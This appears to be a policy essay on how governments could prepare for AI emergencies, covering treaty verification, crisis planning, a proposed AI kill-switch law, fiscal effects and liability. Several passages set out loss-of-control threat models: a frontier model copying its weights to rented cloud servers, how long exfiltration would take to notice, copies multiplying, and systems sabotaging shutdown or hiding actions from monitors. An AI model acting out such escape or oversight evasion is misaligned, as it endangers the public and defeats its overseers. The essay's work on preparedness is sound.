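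Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact based on one principle, that humans must always remain in control of AI. Portfolio reports that Hassabis supports him. A pact that simple would be easy to sign and might give later negotiators something to build on. But every developer already says that its AI is under human control, so a government could sign without changing anything.

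A treaty that set real limits on AI development would need a way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had none, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had much stronger checks. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and examined what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

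The physical inputs to AI development are the easiest to check. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of specialised chips and enough electricity for a city. Governments could track chip sales, and satellites can spot large data centres. But an observer outside the building can't tell whether developers are using the chips to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers. Inspectors would need records of how the chips were used and a way to confirm that nobody had falsified them. They would also need to keep up as better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer chips.

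The milder proposals would be harder to verify across borders than the strict ones. If two countries agreed to switch off their largest data centres, each could check the other's electricity use. But to confirm that a Chinese company had waited 60 days before using a new model in its research, American inspectors would have to know which models it had used for which work. China would want the same access to Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies have found it difficult to give American evaluators that much access.

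## What governments need ready for an emergency

Laws, company safeguards and treaties could all fail to prevent an accident, so governments also need plans in case an AI system does serious harm. Many governments use a risk register, which ranks possible disasters by likelihood and severity, to decide what to plan for. This works well for floods, which have a long record, but badly for dangers as uncertain as those from AGI.

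### What a risk register leaves out

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual likelihood below 1 in 100,000.

The two-year limit is a bigger obstacle than the likelihood limit. Even the sceptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's long debate, 0.12% by 2100, averages about 1.6 in 100,000 a year, but most of that chance probably lies more than two years ahead. Officials also can't rank a risk without entering some likelihood for it.

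A government that prepares for the most likely disaster can still be unprepared for a slightly different one. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's plans did not account for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as many did with COVID-19. Telling people with a cough to stay at home does little to stop such a disease, whereas the ability to test millions of people would have helped against either influenza or COVID-19. An official review later advised the government to prepare for a wider range of scenarios.

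Mengesha and colleagues add that the British register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a lasting pressure on society rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency. By contrast, China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### Planning for abilities instead of events

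A government can also work out what it would need to be able to do in many different crises, without first deciding which is most likely. Defence planners call this capability-based planning. It is closely related to robust decision-making, but tests a government's abilities instead of a single policy. Earlier work on AI emergencies focused on a few threats. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), for example, borrowed ideas from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning to examine how the American government would handle three threats, including loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues try to cover a wider range of threats.

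One study begins by collecting scenarios that differ as much as possible. It covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control, cyberattacks, biological threats, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each kind, the researchers chose three either-or questions in advance and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. For loss of control, they asked whether access to the AI was concentrated or widespread, whether the harm was tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement had taken place. Choosing the questions first makes it harder to fill the list with whatever is in the news. Of the 15 scenarios that the American emergency agency FEMA once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

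The next step is to list capabilities a government might use, each pairing an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". Raters then judge each capability against each scenario. They answer yes or no to three questions: whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how much it would help and how harmful its side effects would be, each on a three-point scale.

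Finally, the government picks a decision rule, which turns the ratings into priorities. The pilot study compared five:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | it helps at least partly and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis and its side effects are not severe |
| Do no harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
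| No substitute | it helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
| Worst case | it meets the "no substitute" test in a scenario that threatens human survival |

Getting the right institutions working on the crisis and acting jointly with other countries both ranked near the top under most of these rules. A government could therefore start on both before deciding how cautious it wants to be. The main exception was the decisive-only rule, because mobilising institutions is useful in nearly any crisis but seldom ends one. Under that rule it counted in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a model that was already in use did best, at 32%.

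Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities that the team had rated, with no substitute for any of the 12. If each of the 12 independently has a 90% chance of working when needed, the chance that all of them work is only 28%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 89%. The raters also thought that governments would usually be unable to improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities.

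The pilot is too small to guide a budget. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and did the rating itself instead of using an expert panel. Each full set of ratings, covering all 65 capabilities across 28 scenarios, would take 1,820 assessments. Some of the answers are guesses, because no government has tried to contain an escaped model. Giving every scenario equal weight is also a choice that affects the results, since a planner who adds five cyberattack scenarios makes cyber defence look more important without claiming that cyberattacks are likely.

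The finding about coordination is the easiest to act on, because governments would lose little by doing so even if the ranking turns out to be wrong. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis now and checking which contacts at AI companies and allied regulators would answer the phone.

### A model on rented computers

One example is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to computers rented from a cloud company and runs there, outside its developer's control.

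The developer has the best chance of noticing the copy, because it has to leave the developer's network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes about nine days, which gives someone a fair chance of spotting it. The cloud company might see only a new paying customer who uses a lot of expensive chips.

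In an emergency, governments would probably depend on what the developer noticed and chose to report. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited outside checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including scheming and deception, but the best evidence of these is usually in the developer's records. The think tank CNAS (2025) wants the American government to build its own capacity to detect emerging AI risks.

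After someone raises the alarm, it may be unclear who is in charge. The police could treat the escape as theft, a cybersecurity agency as an intrusion, and an AI safety institute as a model to study. Officials may not even agree that it is an emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials faced criminals using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had to rely on the developer's own account of its model, and their fictional government had publicly backed the company, so acting against it meant admitting a mistake. Then a competitor published the weights of an equally capable model, and the officials lost their leverage over the first developer. Agreeing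 beforehand on what triggers an emergency response would save time. One trigger could be any frontier model running where its developer can't stop it.

Officials might also not know at first that an AI system was responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises at RAND in which officials, former officials and analysts played the American president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players saw an attack by China as an act of war and considered how to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks. They could not confront China and seek its help at the same time. They asked for faster ways to trace an attack and for a private channel to Beijing, set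 up before any crisis. The AI incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 could serve that purpose if both sides practise using it.

Shutting down the escaped copy might be easy if the cloud company believed the warning, because it could end the customer's contract. A government would need legal power if the company refused or feared a lawsuit, and another government's help if the computers were abroad. The United States has already had to use a power meant for something else. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'* reports that the Commerce Department used export controls when officials wanted to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models.

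### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in July 2026 to create a power for this purpose. A supporter quoted by Lieu's office said that no law guarantees that AI companies can shut down their most powerful models.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, and to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year by offering such systems to others. These companies would have to be able to stop a system running, cut off its users and shut it down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. Defying the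 order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than California's law does. Its definition covers unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. It also covers a system sabotaging its own shutdown or hiding its actions from monitors, even if nobody is hurt.

The bill would be much less useful against the model on rented computers. The order would go to the company that offers the system, but that company's off switch may not work on a copy it doesn't control. A cloud company that only rented out the machines would probably not be covered. The developer would also have 15 days to report the incident. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy would become 32 by the deadline.

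The bill might not apply to the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Congress could fix this by including any test that affects computers outside the company.

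In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough in an emergency. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. His point about speed is persuasive for escaped copies of a model, but less so for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where one order could stop it everywhere. Any safety standard carries the risk that companies will do no more than it requires, which is a reason to raise the standard over time.

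A shutdown can also hurt people who rely on the model. If hospitals use it to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, switching it off without warning could kill patients. The bill would make the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. Players in the exercises that Smith and colleagues ran thought the government had little ability to shut down selected systems, and they didn't know what a wider shutdown would do to the economy. Their ideas for fighting the rogue agents ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a large area. Officials will be willing to switch a model off sooner if hospitals and power companies can manage without it.

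The bill was still in committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

### Jobs and public money

An AI emergency could also be economic. A 2026 report in the same series, RAND's *Infinite Potential*, draws on 26 "Day After AGI" games held between April 2025 and May 2026. In a typical game, 10 to 16 players from government, business and civil society spent two hours responding to an imagined crisis. Players in almost every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining schemes and unemployment systems could respond.

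They also worried about tax, because the American government raises much of its revenue from wages. Suppose a firm replaces an unmarried worker on $80,000 a year with an AI service that costs $20,000. The government loses roughly $21,000 a year in federal income and payroll taxes. The firm saves about $66,000, including its share of payroll tax, and if all of that becomes taxable profit, the 21% corporate tax brings in about $14,000. The government is $7,000 worse off before it pays any unemployment benefit. But if the worker soon finds a similar job elsewhere, the government comes out ahead. The effect on public finances therefore depends largely on how quickly people find new work. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines a similar range of possibilities for the federal debt, combining faster growth with job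 losses, greater inequality and a larger share of income for owners of capital.

RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses pass a set level. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away could support this, because the spending never starts if the losses never come. An ordinary recession might also trigger the spending, but that would probably be tolerable, since governments often spend more in recessions anyway. RAND also suggests piloting shorter working weeks and a universal basic income, and coordinating AI taxes internationally so that companies can't avoid them by moving their profits elsewhere.

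The games are better evidence of what people would want in a crisis than of how likely one is. The players had to accept the crisis they were given, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most employers to adopt AI far more slowly than the games assumed. A further recommendation, that governments learn to evaluate frontier models themselves, is easier to justify because the European officials, in a very different exercise, also found that governments lack this ability.

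RAND's European researchers consider the EU underprepared for AGI and warn that, on present trends, it may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic decline relative to its rivals. They want the president of the European Commission to order an AGI Preparedness Report with the authority of Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI without losing its sovereignty, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability.

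Such a report would prepare governments only if they acted on it. A year after Draghi's report, the European Policy Innovation Council counted about a tenth of his recommendations as fully carried out. But a plan that governments ignore at first can become useful later. Chatham House (2026) argues that lasting international rules more often follow disasters than foresight, as nuclear safety agreements followed Chernobyl, and that an AI crisis could briefly make cooperation possible. Governments would be more likely to use that moment well if they already had written proposals.

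### Measures that help whatever the cause

Some preparations are useful even if the crisis has nothing to do with AI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover, should be a core part of a country's AI strategy. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week can keep treating patients whether its computers are taken down by AI agents, ransomware or a flood in the server room.

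Patching, or installing fixes for known software flaws, is among the cheapest of these measures. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack two months before the attack disrupted Britain's health service in May 2017. But patching requires enough technicians, especially as AI finds more flaws.

Backups help only if an attack can't reach them. When malware struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it wiped almost all of the servers that controlled access to the company's network. Those servers were backups for one another. Maersk recovered the data from a single server in Ghana, which had survived because a power cut had taken it offline.

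Manual fallbacks can keep essential work going in the meantime. After a ransomware attack in 2019, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro ran many of its operations by hand and restored its systems from backups without paying the ransom, though the attack cost it tens of millions of dollars. A fallback like this requires staff who remember how to do the work, and the study of tumour detection suggested that such skills can fade quickly.

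Biosecurity measures can also work whatever the cause of an outbreak. Sewage monitoring can reveal an outbreak early whether it began with an AI-assisted attack, a laboratory leak or an infected animal, and a good mask filters out even viruses that haven't been identified. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which makes a deliberate attack harder with or without AI.

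These measures limit damage without removing its source. If rogue agents are still active, they can attack a restored network again, perhaps with a better method. Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Some players in RAND's exercises expected rogue agents to compromise the telephone networks too, so they wanted a separate way to communicate. Stocks of masks and spare servers would not help if a politician used AI to take control of a government.

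### Making developers pay for the harm

Regulators find it hard to write rules against harms they can't identify in advance. Courts have less difficulty because they decide who should pay after the harm has happened. Under the usual rule of negligence, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult if nobody knew what precautions were needed. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to look for dangers that regulators haven't listed. It also knows its own model better than a regulator does. American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. A victim would still have to trace the harm to the model, and a court might not award compensation for a completely unexpected kind of harm.

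A developer's incentive to pay for safeguards weakens when the damage could exceed everything it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion can spend $200 million on a safeguard that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society. But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, so the safeguard is worth only $50 million to it, and it won't buy it.

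Something similar happened at Fukushima. Japanese law made nuclear operators strictly liable without limit, but the plant's owner, TEPCO, had not acted on its own 2008 estimate that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres. The claims after the 2011 disaster far exceeded what TEPCO could pay, and the government had to rescue the company.

Compulsory insurance would help with moderate losses, because insurers with their own money at stake would inspect developers and charge careless ones more. For very large losses, insurers would have no past claims to base prices on, and none could pay out $1 trillion. The American nuclear industry partly solves this problem by requiring each operator to buy about $500 million of private cover and all operators to share the cost of a bigger accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care about its competitors'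 safety. A similar pool for frontier AI would have few members, though some would be very rich companies.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a more radical remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since no court could collect full damages after a catastrophe, he wants courts to charge developers for the risk earlier. When a smaller accident shows that a developer took a risk too large to insure, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation.

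In the example above, the possible loss exceeds what the company could pay by $950 billion. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the expected unpaid loss is $950 million. Suppose the same fault also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident that does $100 million of damage. To make the company bear the full risk on average, the court would have to award $9.5 billion in punitive damages after the small accident. Facing that prospect, the company would buy the $200 million safeguard.

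That award would be 95 times the victim's loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil accepts that legislatures might have to act, but a statute could not override a constitutional limit.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objects to governing AI through lawsuits because judges and juries would then set technical policy case by case. He has proposed protecting developers from some claims if they accept oversight by private bodies. This would make developers' obligations more predictable but weaken their incentive to look for dangers that the private bodies had missed.

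Weil's proposal also works only if a small accident happens before the large one and a court can estimate the odds of the large one. If the chance of disaster in the example were a hundred times lower, the right award would be $95 million instead of $9.5 billion. The break-in at Hugging Face is close to the cases he has in mind, since the damage was modest but the behaviour was alarming. If Hugging Face had sued under his rule, the court would have had to decide how much catastrophic risk the attack revealed, and Christiano and Narayanan could honestly have given it opposing testimony.
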